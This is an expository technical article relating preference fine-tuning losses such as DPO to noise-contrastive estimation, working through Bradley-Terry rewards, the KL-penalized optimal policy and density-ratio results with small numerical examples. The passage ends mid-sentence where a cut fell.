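# What contrastive estimation theory predicts about the failures of preference fine-tuning

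## What are preference losses, energy-based models and noise-contrastive estimation?

Preference fine-tuning trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each comparison consists of a prompt and two responses, one of which a human annotator, or sometimes another model, has marked as better. This stage usually follows pretraining on a large body of text and supervised fine-tuning on good answers. Developers use it to make the model produce more of what people find helpful or safe.

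The loss functions that developers use for preference fine-tuning have nearly the same form as noise-contrastive estimation (NCE), a statistical method from 2010 for fitting models whose probabilities cannot be computed directly. Statisticians have proved much about when NCE recovers the right distribution and how much accuracy it loses. Those results are relevant to preference fine-tuning, where practitioners repeatedly see outcomes that seem odd at first, such as chosen responses becoming less probable during training.

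### Policies, pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A language model gives a probability to every possible response to a prompt. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Reinforcement learning researchers call a distribution over possible actions a policy, and researchers also use the term for a language model in training. The policy $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ gives the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$ under weights $\theta$. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training.

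Take the prompt "How long should I boil an egg?" and pretend that only three responses to it exist:

- A: "Seven minutes for a soft yolk, eleven for a firm one."
- B: "Ten minutes."
- C: "That depends on your taste."

Suppose the reference model gives responses A and B a probability of 1/4 each and response C a probability of 1/2. An annotator who reads A and C and picks A produces a preference pair, with A as the chosen response and C as the rejected one.

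Another annotator might have picked C. To learn from choices that vary, one needs an assumption about how they vary, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. Every response has a score, here called its reward $r(x,y)$, and the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2),$$

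where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards of the two responses and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Put differently, the log-odds of a preference equal the difference between the two rewards.

Let the rewards of A, B and C be log 4, log 2 and 0, using natural logarithms. Their exponentials are 4, 2 and 1, so annotators prefer A to B in 4 cases out of 6, B to C in 2 out of 3, and A to C in 4 out of 5. Adding 10 to all three rewards would not change these figures, so comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. The odds are 2 to 1 for A over B and 2 to 1 for B over C, so the model requires odds of 4 to 1 for A over C, though real annotators' preferences need not fit this pattern.

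### Reward models and the KL penalty

Before 2023 the standard way to train on preferences, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), had separate stages. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set them out as follows. Developers sample pairs of responses from the fine-tuned model and have annotators label them. They then fit a reward model $r_\phi$, typically the same language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, by minimizing

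$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. This is plain maximum likelihood under the Bradley-Terry model: it looks for the rewards that make the annotators' actual choices most probable.

After that comes reinforcement learning. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so as to raise

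$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The subtracted term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses that the policy produces. It is zero when the policy and reference agree, and it grows as the policy moves probability onto responses that are rare under the reference. The coefficient $\beta$ sets its weight. Without the penalty, the best policy for the egg question would answer A every time. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on responses like those that annotators compared, and a policy trained only to maximize reward tends to produce only a few different answers.

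This objective has an exact solution. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of a course on post-training, works through the algebra line by line. Write the penalty inside the average, divide by $-\beta$, and the task becomes to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}\right].$$

This would be a KL divergence between the policy and the expression in the denominator, were it not that the denominator fails to sum to 1. Call its sum over all responses $Z(x)$. Dividing by $Z(x)$ turns the denominator into a proper distribution, at the cost of a leftover term $-\log Z(x)$ that no choice of policy can affect. A KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is

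$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \cdot e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by the exponential of that response's reward divided by beta, then rescales the results so they sum to one. For the egg question, the calculation fits in a small table.

| Response | Reference | exp(reward) | Product | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 1/2 |
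| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.25 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| B | 0.25 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| C | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

With $\beta = 1$ the products sum to 2, which is $Z(x)$. Annotators prefer B to C two times out of three, yet the optimal policy gives B and C the same probability, because C started out twice as likely as B. Halving $\beta$ squares the exponentials to 16, 4 and 1, and moves the policy much further from its starting point.

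### How DPO drops the reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, reads the formula for the optimum backwards. If every reward function has its optimal policy, then from an optimal policy one can work out the reward. Take the logarithm of both sides, multiply by beta and rearrange:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

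As it stands this is of little use, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same number in both. On subtraction it disappears:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right).$$

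What remains is to put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ where the unknown $\pi^*$ stands and to maximize the likelihood of the annotators' choices, just as one would for a reward model. The result is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Here $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ is called the implicit reward. At the optimum for the egg question with $\beta = 1$, the implicit rewards of A, B and C are $\log 2$, 0 and $-\log 2$, while the true rewards were $\log 4$, $\log 2$ and 0. Each implicit reward is too low by $\log 2$, which equals $\log Z(x)$, but the differences between them are correct. A leads C by $\log 4$ on either scale, which gives the same 80 percent preference. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, writing rewards in this form loses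 no generality, because any reward function can be turned into the implicit reward of some policy by adding an amount that depends only on the prompt. Their proof does not cover what the policy converges to under this loss, or under what conditions.

The gradient shows what a training step does to a single pair. A step of gradient descent moves the weights in the direction

$$\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big],$$

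where $\hat r$ is the implicit reward. The bracket pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down. The factor in front is large when the implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly and shrinks as they come to rank it correctly. At the start of training, policy and reference are identical, every implicit reward is zero and every pair gets a weight of 1/2. Once A leads C by log 4, a pair with A chosen gets a weight of only 0.2, while a pair with C chosen gets 0.8. This weighting matters in practice: when Rafailov and colleagues left it out, the model could degenerate.

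DPO was appealing because it needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. The first experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61 percent of the time. The figure was 57 percent for proximal policy optimization (PPO), then the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for preference fine-tuning.

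The source of the compared responses will matter for the statistics. The recipe calls for sampling them from the reference model, but developers often reuse public collections of pairs that another model wrote, and that model may not be available. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the chosen responses and use the result as the reference, to narrow the gap between the reference model and the distribution the pairs came from.

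### Energy-based models and the trouble with Z

The optimal policy belongs to a wider class. An energy-based model, in the definition that Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, give, assigns every outcome an energy and makes its probability proportional to the exponential of minus that energy. With a score $s$ in place of minus the energy,

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(s_\theta(x,y))}{Z_\theta(x)}, \qquad Z_\theta(x) = \sum_{y'} \exp(s_\theta(x,y')).$$

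Physicists call such distributions Gibbs distributions. Their advantage is that any neural network that maps a prompt and a response to a number can serve as the score. Their drawback is the normalizing constant, or partition function, $Z_\theta(x)$, which is the same for all responses to a given prompt but differs between prompts and changes whenever the weights change.

For text, this sum has too many terms to compute. *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* (Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,096 tokens and continuations 40 tokens long, which gives $50{,}096^{40}$, or about $10^{188}$, possible continuations. An ordinary language model avoids the problem by normalizing one token at a time, so forty sums of 50,096 terms each give the exact probability of a continuation. This doesn't work when the score applies to the whole response, as a reward does.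 Deng and colleagues multiplied a frozen language model's probability by $\exp(-E)$, where $E$ is a learned energy, and divided by $Z$. The result, called a residual energy-based model, has the same form as the KL-penalized optimum, with $-E$ in place of the reward divided by beta.

Training cannot leave out the normalizing constant $Z$. *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (Gutmann, Kleinegesse and Rhodes, 2022) illustrates this with a bell curve of unknown width. The log-likelihood of the data is the sum of a term from the energy, which rises as the curve gets wider, and a term from the normalizing constant, which falls. The best width is where the two balance. Without the normalizing constant, the best width would be infinite whatever the data. In the egg example, dropping $Z$ would let training raise the scores of all three responses without limit.

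With $Z$ in place, maximum likelihood has a simple gradient. For one observed response $y$,

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta s_\theta(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta s_\theta(x,y')\big].$$

The average on the right is the derivative of $\log Z$, because differentiating the sum multiplies each response's score gradient by $\exp(s)/Z$, which is the response's probability. So training raises scores on data and lowers them on the model's own samples. Suppose each response to the egg question has its own adjustable score, and the model currently gives A, B and C probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Observing A pushes A's score by +0.75, B's by −0.25 and C's by −0.5. If A, B and C occur in the data with frequencies 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the average pushes are +0.25, 0 and −0.25. The average pushes become zero once the model's probabilities match the frequencies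 in the data.

Negatives are the examples whose scores training pushes down. Maximum likelihood needs new negatives sampled from the current model at every step, which for unnormalized models of text is nearly as hard as computing $Z$. Samplers that follow a gradient need continuous data, and text is discrete. Gibbs sampling redraws one position at a time, and each redraw would take one pass through the network for every word in the vocabulary, as Deng and colleagues point out.

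Much of the history of the field is a search for negatives that take less computation to produce. Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, observed that even approximating the derivatives of the normalizing term was hard, and proposed an objective whose derivatives were easier to approximate. Its negatives come from short sampling runs that start at the data. Noah Smith and Jason Eisner's contrastive estimation (2005) compared each observed sentence with a neighborhood of altered versions. Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010), in *Noise-contrastive estimation*, drew negatives from a fixed, known distribution and trained a classifier to tell them from data. DPO, which appeared in May 2023, was instead derived from the reinforcement learning objective. According to Lambert, people took until about that autumn to find data and settings that made it work,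 and models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then brought it into wide use.

### Estimation by telling data from noise

Noise-contrastive estimation (NCE) estimates an unknown distribution by learning how it differs from a known one. Gutmann and Hyvärinen learn this difference by training a logistic regression to distinguish real data from samples of a noise distribution they choose.

Suppose the data distribution over responses A, B and C is 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the noise distribution is 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. In an equal mixture of data and noise samples, an A is twice as likely to be data as noise, a B is equally likely to be either, and a C is half as likely to be data as noise. A good classifier will learn these odds of 2, 1 and 1/2. Multiplying each noise probability by the matching odds gives the data distribution, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, without a sum over the set of responses.

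The binary form of NCE puts an energy-based model inside the classifier. Leave the prompt aside for a moment and write the model's log-probability as $s_\theta(y) - c$, where $c$ stands in for $\log Z$ but is simply one more parameter to learn. With $\nu$ noise samples for every data point and noise distribution $p_n$, the classifier's log-odds that $y$ is data are

$$h(y) = s_\theta(y) - c - \log p_n(y) - \log \nu,$$

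and the loss is the ordinary one for logistic regression:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{binary}}(\theta, c) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{data}}\big[\log \sigma(h(y))\big] - \nu\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_n}\big[\log\big(1 - \sigma(h(y))\big)\big].$$

Maximum likelihood cannot treat the constant this way, because changing $c$ alone could make the likelihood arbitrarily large. In noise-contrastive estimation, the noise samples prevent this. Suppose the scores of A, B and C are log 4, log 2 and log 2. Their exponentials sum to 8, so the right value of $c$ is log 8. If $c$ were 0, the classifier would give odds of 4 to 1 that a C is data, when the true odds are 1 to 2. It would therefore mislabel much of the noise as data, and the loss would be high. The loss is lowest at $c = \log 8$.

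Deng and colleagues trained their text model with this kind of loss, but without the learned constant. They used the frozen language model as the noise distribution. Because the language model is also a factor in the residual model, it cancels in the log-odds, leaving only the negative energy. Training then amounts to fitting a classifier that distinguishes human text from machine text.

A conditional model has a separate normalizing constant for every prompt, so the binary form would need a separate $c$ for each. Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, consider next-word prediction, where the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length. In earlier work, Andriy Mnih and Yee Whye Teh had set every $c$ to zero and reported that this worked well, but did not explain why.

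The ranking form needs no constant at all. Take one real response $y_0$, hide it among $K$ noise samples $y_1, \dots, y_K$ for the same prompt, and train the model to pick it out:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ranking}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\exp(s_\theta(x,y_0))/p_n(y_0 \mid x)}{\sum_{k=0}^{K} \exp(s_\theta(x,y_k))/p_n(y_k \mid x)}\right].$$

Replacing each exponential with a true model probability would divide every term in the numerator and denominator by the same $Z_\theta(x)$, which would cancel and leave the fraction unchanged. Ranking NCE therefore provides no information about $Z$, and anyone who wants actual probabilities has to estimate it separately. Dai and Du show that the gradient is the maximum likelihood gradient with the average over the model's own samples replaced by a weighted average over the $K+1$ candidates. Candidates get more weight when their probability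 under the model is higher relative to their probability under the noise distribution.

With a single noise sample, the ranking task is to identify the real response from two candidates. If the candidates are A and C, their ratios of data probability to noise probability are 2 and 1/2, so a well-trained model assigns A a probability of 2/(2 + 1/2), or 80 percent, of being the real response.

### Consistency and efficiency

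Two properties determine whether such a loss gives good estimates. An estimator is consistent if its estimates converge to the true value as the data grow. For example, the share of A among $n$ responses drawn from the data distribution is a consistent estimate of A's probability. If that probability is 0.5, the share may be 0.6 after ten draws, but it converges to 0.5 as $n$ grows. The width of the bell curve fitted without its normalizing constant is an inconsistent estimate, because it is infinite however many observations there are.

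*Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics* (Gutmann and Hyvärinen, 2012) proves that binary NCE is consistent, assuming that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the data distribution exactly. Besides regularity conditions like those for maximum likelihood, the proof also requires the noise distribution to give positive probability to everything that can occur in the data. Suppose the noise in the egg example never contained B. The classifier could then label every B as data with complete confidence, whether B made up a quarter of the data or a thousandth of it.

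Ma and Collins extended the theory to conditional models. The binary form with one shared constant is consistent if that constant fits every prompt or, equivalently, if the score function is flexible enough to absorb the differences between prompts. The ranking form is consistent without this requirement, for any number of noise samples, even one.

Statistical efficiency describes how small an estimator's error is for a given amount of data. Maximum likelihood is the usual benchmark because, in large samples and under regularity conditions, no well-behaved estimator has a smaller variance. The share of A in 100 draws has a standard error of 0.05. An estimator with twice the variance would have a standard error of about 0.07 and need 200 draws to reach 0.05.

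Gutmann and Hyvärinen calculate that if the noise distribution equals the data distribution and the model is already normalized, the variance of the NCE estimate is $1 + 1/\nu$ times that of maximum likelihood, where $\nu$ is the number of noise samples per data point. One noise sample per data point therefore doubles the variance, while ten increase it by only 10%. As $\nu$ grows without limit, the extra variance disappears for any valid noise distribution, and Ma and Collins prove the corresponding result for both forms in the conditional setting. The choice of noise matters more when there are few noise samples. If the noise looks nothing like the data, the two are easy to tell apart, and a classifier can succeed while learning little about how the data are distributed.

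For a single noise sample, the ranking loss simplifies to

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\big[s_\theta(x,y_0) - \log p_n(y_0 \mid x)\big] - \big[s_\theta(x,y_1) - \log p_n(y_1 \mid x)\big]\Big)\Big].$$

The DPO loss is also the negative log of a logistic function, applied to the difference between two log-ratios. The policy replaces NCE's model in these ratios, and the reference model replaces the noise distribution. Dai and Du liken DPO to ranking NCE with two candidates, since the normalizing constant cancels between the chosen and rejected responses, as it does between the real response and the noise in ranking NCE.

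## What does a pairwise preference loss estimate?

DPO can estimate different quantities from two datasets with the same format, a prompt with one chosen and one rejected response. In judged pairs, a judge picks the better of two sampled responses, and the loss recovers differences in reward. In two-source pairs, the chosen response comes from one source, such as a strong model, and the rejected one comes from another, such as a weak model, without anyone comparing them. The loss then recovers how much more often one source produces a given response than the other does. NCE also has two sources, data and noise, so its theory applies most directly to two-source pairs.

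### DPO as ranking NCE with one negative

The resemblance between the DPO loss and ranking NCE becomes an identity once one picks the right energy-based model. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, write $\mu$ for the distribution that supplies the rejected responses and define

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_\theta(x)}\; \mu(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}.$$

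The score of a response in this model is $\log \mu$ plus the implicit reward $\hat r$. Ranking NCE subtracts the log-probability of the noise from every score. With $\mu$ as the noise distribution, the two $\log\mu$ terms cancel and only the implicit reward remains. For a real response $y_0$ and a single noise sample $y_1$, the loss is then

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_0) - \hat r(x,y_1)\big),$$

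which is the DPO loss, with the chosen response as the real one and the rejected response as the noise. Chen and colleagues conclude that rejected responses are samples for estimating the normalizing constant. With $M$ of them, the estimate is the average of $\exp(\hat r)$ over $M+1$ candidates. DPO has $M = 1$, so it estimates a sum over all possible responses from two, one of which is the chosen response itself.

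The identity holds for any beta and any $\mu$, but $p_\theta$ is usually a distorted version of the policy. It equals the policy when beta is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, because $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ then cancels in the definition above. Ma and Collins's consistency result for ranking NCE then applies directly to the policy, so with unlimited data and a flexible enough policy, minimizing the loss recovers the distribution of the chosen responses. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses has the same minimizer, so the rejected responses would affect how fast the estimate converges but not its limit. *PIPA* (2025), which treats alignment as statistical estimation under prior constraints, likewise finds that DPO implicitly equates the distribution of negative responses with a prior, and the reference model serves as that prior.

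Dai and Du describe BBox-Adapter, a method that deliberately uses this setup to adapt language models available only through a paid interface that hides token probabilities. A small model learns an energy by ranking NCE, with good responses for the target domain as positives and the large model's own responses as negatives. As in Deng and colleagues' text model, the large model's probabilities cancel, so the method doesn't need them.

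For other settings, one can solve for the policy. Ranking NCE drives $p_\theta$ toward the distribution of chosen responses, $\pi_w$. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

In practice beta is rarely near 1. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.03 to 0.1 as the common range, so the exponent lies between 10 and 33. The argument also assumes that the real response is drawn independently of the noise sample it is paired with. That assumption fails when an annotator reads two responses and picks one, because whether a response is chosen then depends on the other response.

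### Judged pairs

For judged pairs it is easier to start from a single comparison. Let $\eta$ be the probability that the judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and let $u$ be the difference between their implicit rewards. The expected loss on this pair is

$$-\eta \log \sigma(u) - (1-\eta)\log\sigma(-u).$$

The derivative of the expected loss with respect to the implicit reward difference $u$ is $\sigma(u) - \eta$, which is zero at $u = \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$. The loss is therefore minimized when $u$ equals the log-odds of the preference, as *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) also derives. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these log-odds equal the true reward difference $r_1 - r_2$, so using the true rewards as scores minimizes the expected loss for every pair at once.

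A pair's frequency in the data scales its term in the loss but does not move that term's minimum. The distribution that supplied the responses therefore does not affect the estimate, as long as the comparisons link all the responses to one another. In the egg question, annotators prefer A to B and B to C with odds of 2 to 1. Suppose 90 percent of the comparisons are between A and B, 10 percent are between B and C, and none are between A and C. A gap of log 2 for each observed pair still minimizes the loss, and the two gaps add up to log 4 between A and C. At a beta of 1, the policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, as it would if annotators had compared all pairs equally often.

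This result helps developers who reuse public comparisons written by another model, but it depends on the Bradley-Terry model, a flexible policy and plenty of data. It also applies to the labels as recorded, including any errors. If a tenth of the labels flip at random, the 80 percent preference for A over C becomes 74 percent in the data, and the gap that DPO learns shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05.

The loss estimates how responses compare in their ratio of policy to reference probability. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that a response with a higher ratio doesn't necessarily have a higher policy probability. In the egg example, the optimal policy gives B and C the same probability although annotators prefer B. If they had preferred B by odds of only 1.5 to 1, B would have ended up less probable than C, and the pair would still have counted as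 correctly ranked under the loss.

### Two-source pairs

Now let the chosen response come from a distribution $\pi_w(\cdot \mid x)$ and the rejected one, independently, from $\pi_l(\cdot \mid x)$. Pan and colleagues show that the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

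which is the formula from NCE with $\pi_l$ in place of $\mu$. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove the matching statement for scores: a Bradley-Terry model fitted to such pairs learns the log density ratio $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$.

Pan and colleagues' proof takes a functional derivative of the loss, but a shorter one reuses the calculation for a single comparison. Fix a prompt and two different responses $y$ and $y'$. The data contain the pair with $y$ chosen and $y'$ rejected with probability $a = \pi_w(y)\,\pi_l(y')$, and the reverse with probability $b = \pi_w(y')\,\pi_l(y)$. Together they contribute

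$$-a\log\sigma(u) - b\log\sigma(-u)$$

to the loss, where $u = \hat r(y) - \hat r(y')$. The minimum is at

$$u = \log\frac{a}{b} = \log\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)} - \log\frac{\pi_w(y')}{\pi_l(y')}.$$

The right-hand side is a difference of two terms that each depend on only one response, so setting the implicit reward to $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ plus a constant minimizes every pair's contribution at once. Pairs in which both sources produced the same response contribute $\log 2$ under any policy. Since the implicit reward is $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, dividing by $\beta$ and exponentiating gives the formula.

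The proof doesn't assume that anyone has preferences, but it does require both sources to give positive probability to the responses in question. If the strong source sometimes produces a response that the weak source never does, the ratio is infinite, and the loss keeps falling as the policy moves more probability onto that response.

A small example shows how far the result can lie from either source.

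| Response | Reference | Chosen source | Rejected source | Density ratio | Policy, β = 1 | Policy, β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.002 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.51 | 0.998 |
| Third | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1/3 | 0.06 | below 0.001 |

With a beta of 1, multiplying the reference by the density ratio gives 0.5, 0.6 and 0.067, and dividing by their sum gives the policy. The chosen and rejected sources both produce the first response most often, and at the same rate, so seeing it doesn't help identify which source a text came from. The second response is the most likely under the policy because it is twice as common among chosen responses as among rejected ones. At a beta of 0.1, the ratios are raised to the tenth power, so the factor of 2 becomes 1,024. The policy then produces the second response more than 99 percent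 of the time, while the chosen source produces it only 40 percent of the time.

Even small differences between sources grow this way. A response that is 10 percent more common in the chosen source gains a factor of 2.6 at a beta of 0.1, and about 24 at 0.03. These figures describe the minimum of the loss, and a short training run on limited data will usually stop well before reaching it.

Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve. Their illustration is the case where beta is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, so the policy reproduces the source of the chosen responses. The formula gives no such limit for smaller values of beta, though their experiments on response quality are a separate matter. If the rejected responses in the example above come from the reference model and beta is 0.1, the policy still puts 91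 percent of its probability on the second response. That policy could be better or worse than the source of the chosen responses, depending on how good the second response is.

One can also run the formula backwards and ask which rejected responses would produce a desired policy. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) does so for the case where the chosen responses are ordinary samples from the reference model. To reach a target policy $\pi^*$, the rejected responses must follow

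$$\pi_l(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi^*(y)}\right)^{\beta}.$$

With a beta of 1, training would move the reference model in the table to probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 if the rejected source had probabilities of about 0.44, 0.20 and 0.36. The chosen responses are no better than what the model already writes, so all the information comes from what the rejected source overproduces.

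### What the mutual-information derivation adds

A different derivation starts from mutual information, which measures how much knowing one random quantity reduces uncertainty about another. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (Lv, Sun et al., 2025) assumes a chosen source and a rejected source and looks for a policy that shares as much information as possible with the chosen one. Mutual information is hard to compute, so the paper uses the Donsker-Varadhan bound. By this bound, mutual information is at least the average of $T$ over matched samples minus the log of the average of $e^T$ over unmatched ones, for any scoring function $T$. The paper approximates the average of $e^T$ with one chosen response, scored $T_w$, and one rejected response, scored $T_l$. This turns the bound into $\log\sigma(T_w - T_l)$, the log-likelihood of a Bradley-Terry reward model, and replacing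 $T$ with the policy's log-ratio gives DPO. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) derives a pairwise contrastive loss from InfoNCE, a related bound common in representation learning.

Since the loss is the same, so is its minimizer, and the derivation says nothing new about what DPO estimates. Its use is that it connects DPO to a literature on estimators of mutual information, some of which behave better when negatives are scarce. Lv and colleagues argue that the Donsker-Varadhan estimator has high variance with a single negative, and in a simulation with two correlated Gaussian variables they find much steadier gradients with an estimator based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence. They turn that estimator into a new loss, Mutual Information Optimization (MIO). With $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, it is

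$$\log\!\Big(1 + \frac{1}{\rho(y_w)}\Big) + \tfrac12 \log\big(1 + \rho(y_w)\big) + \tfrac12 \log\big(1 + \rho(y_l)\big).$$

The new estimator changes the target as well as the noise. Averaging this loss over the two sources and setting its derivative to zero for each response gives

$$\rho(y) = \frac{\pi_w(y)}{\tfrac12\pi_w(y) + \tfrac12\pi_l(y)},$$

leaving aside the requirement that the policy's probabilities sum to 1. The comparison is now between the chosen source and an equal mixture of both sources, and this ratio can never exceed 2. In the table above, the mixture happens to equal the reference model. MIO would therefore return exactly 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the chosen source, where DPO at a beta of 0.1 goes almost entirely to the second response. Lv and colleagues report that MIO also lessens the late fall in the probability of chosen responses that DPO shows.

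The argument that preference training can only amplify abilities the base model already has rules out little in practice. It relies on the fact that the reference probability multiplies everything else in the optimal policy, so a response that starts at zero stays there. This is true of the formula, but a language model computes its token probabilities with a softmax function, which never returns exactly zero, and an exponent of 10 or more can make a very rare response common.

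### Why the density ratio is wrong for judged pairs

The density-ratio formula gives the wrong reward gap when applied to the marginal distributions of chosen and rejected responses in judged pairs. Suppose only two responses exist, the true reward gap between them is 1, and annotators always see both. They pick the better response with probability $\sigma(1)$, or 73 percent. The better response therefore makes up 73 percent of the chosen responses and 27 percent of the rejected ones, a log-ratio of 1. These figures are reversed for the worse response, so its log-ratio is −1. The difference between the two log-ratios implies a reward gap of 2, twice the true gap.

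The DPO loss itself does not lead to this mistake, because minimizing it gives odds of 73 to 27 between the two orderings, and so a gap of 1. The mistake comes from treating the chosen and rejected responses as independent. In judged data, the better response is rejected exactly when the worse one is chosen, so using both marginal distributions counts the same event twice.

With many possible responses, the error can go in the other direction. If judged pairs are sampled at random, the log-ratio of the marginals is the log-odds of a response's average win rate against all its opponents. Suppose half of all responses have a reward of 4, the other half have a reward of 0, and no response is compared with itself. A high-reward response wins 50 percent of its comparisons with other high-reward responses and 98 percent of those with low-reward ones, for an average of 74 percent. The marginals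 then imply a reward gap of 2.1 between the two groups, about half the true gap of 4, because averaging over opponents of different strength shrinks the difference.

Pan and colleagues use both settings. They begin with sampled pairs and Bradley-Terry labels, then assume "for simplicity" that chosen and rejected responses are independent before stating the density-ratio theorem. They say their formula agrees with the usual reward-based optimum "in certain cases", but those cases are exceptions when the data are judged pairs.

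### The conditional preference distribution

Pukdee and colleagues define one object that covers both kinds of data. For a given prompt, let $a$ again be the probability that a pair in the dataset has $y$ chosen and $y'$ rejected, and $b$ the probability of the reverse. The conditional preference distribution is the share of comparisons between the two responses in which $y$ is the chosen one:

$$\omega = \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

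The same pairwise preference loss estimates different quantities depending on how the pairs were made. When a judge labels two sampled responses, the loss estimates the probability that the judge prefers one to the other, because the probability of sampling the pair cancels. When the chosen response comes from one source and the rejected response from another, the estimate reflects the ratio of the two sources' densities, whether or not anyone would prefer the responses in that order.

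A Bradley-Terry model can reproduce this distribution exactly if and only if the odds $a/b$ have the form $h(x,y)/h(x,y')$ for every pair, for some positive function $h$. Judged pairs that follow the Bradley-Terry model satisfy this with $h = e^r$, and independent sources satisfy it with $h = \pi_w/\pi_l$. Pukdee and colleagues also prove the converse, that whenever a Bradley-Terry model fits the conditional preferences, some pair of independent sources would have produced the same preferences. For the two responses with a reward gap of 1, one such pair is a rejected source that picks each response half the time and a chosen source that picks the better one 73 percent of the time. The density ratio of these hypothetical sources gives the right gap. The marginals of the judged data don't, because the actual rejected responses split 27 to 73 instead of evenly.

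Real preferences often fit no Bradley-Terry model. To find out what the loss estimates then, group its terms by pair. If $w$ is the share of the data that compares $y$ with $y'$, the loss for a given prompt is the sum over pairs of

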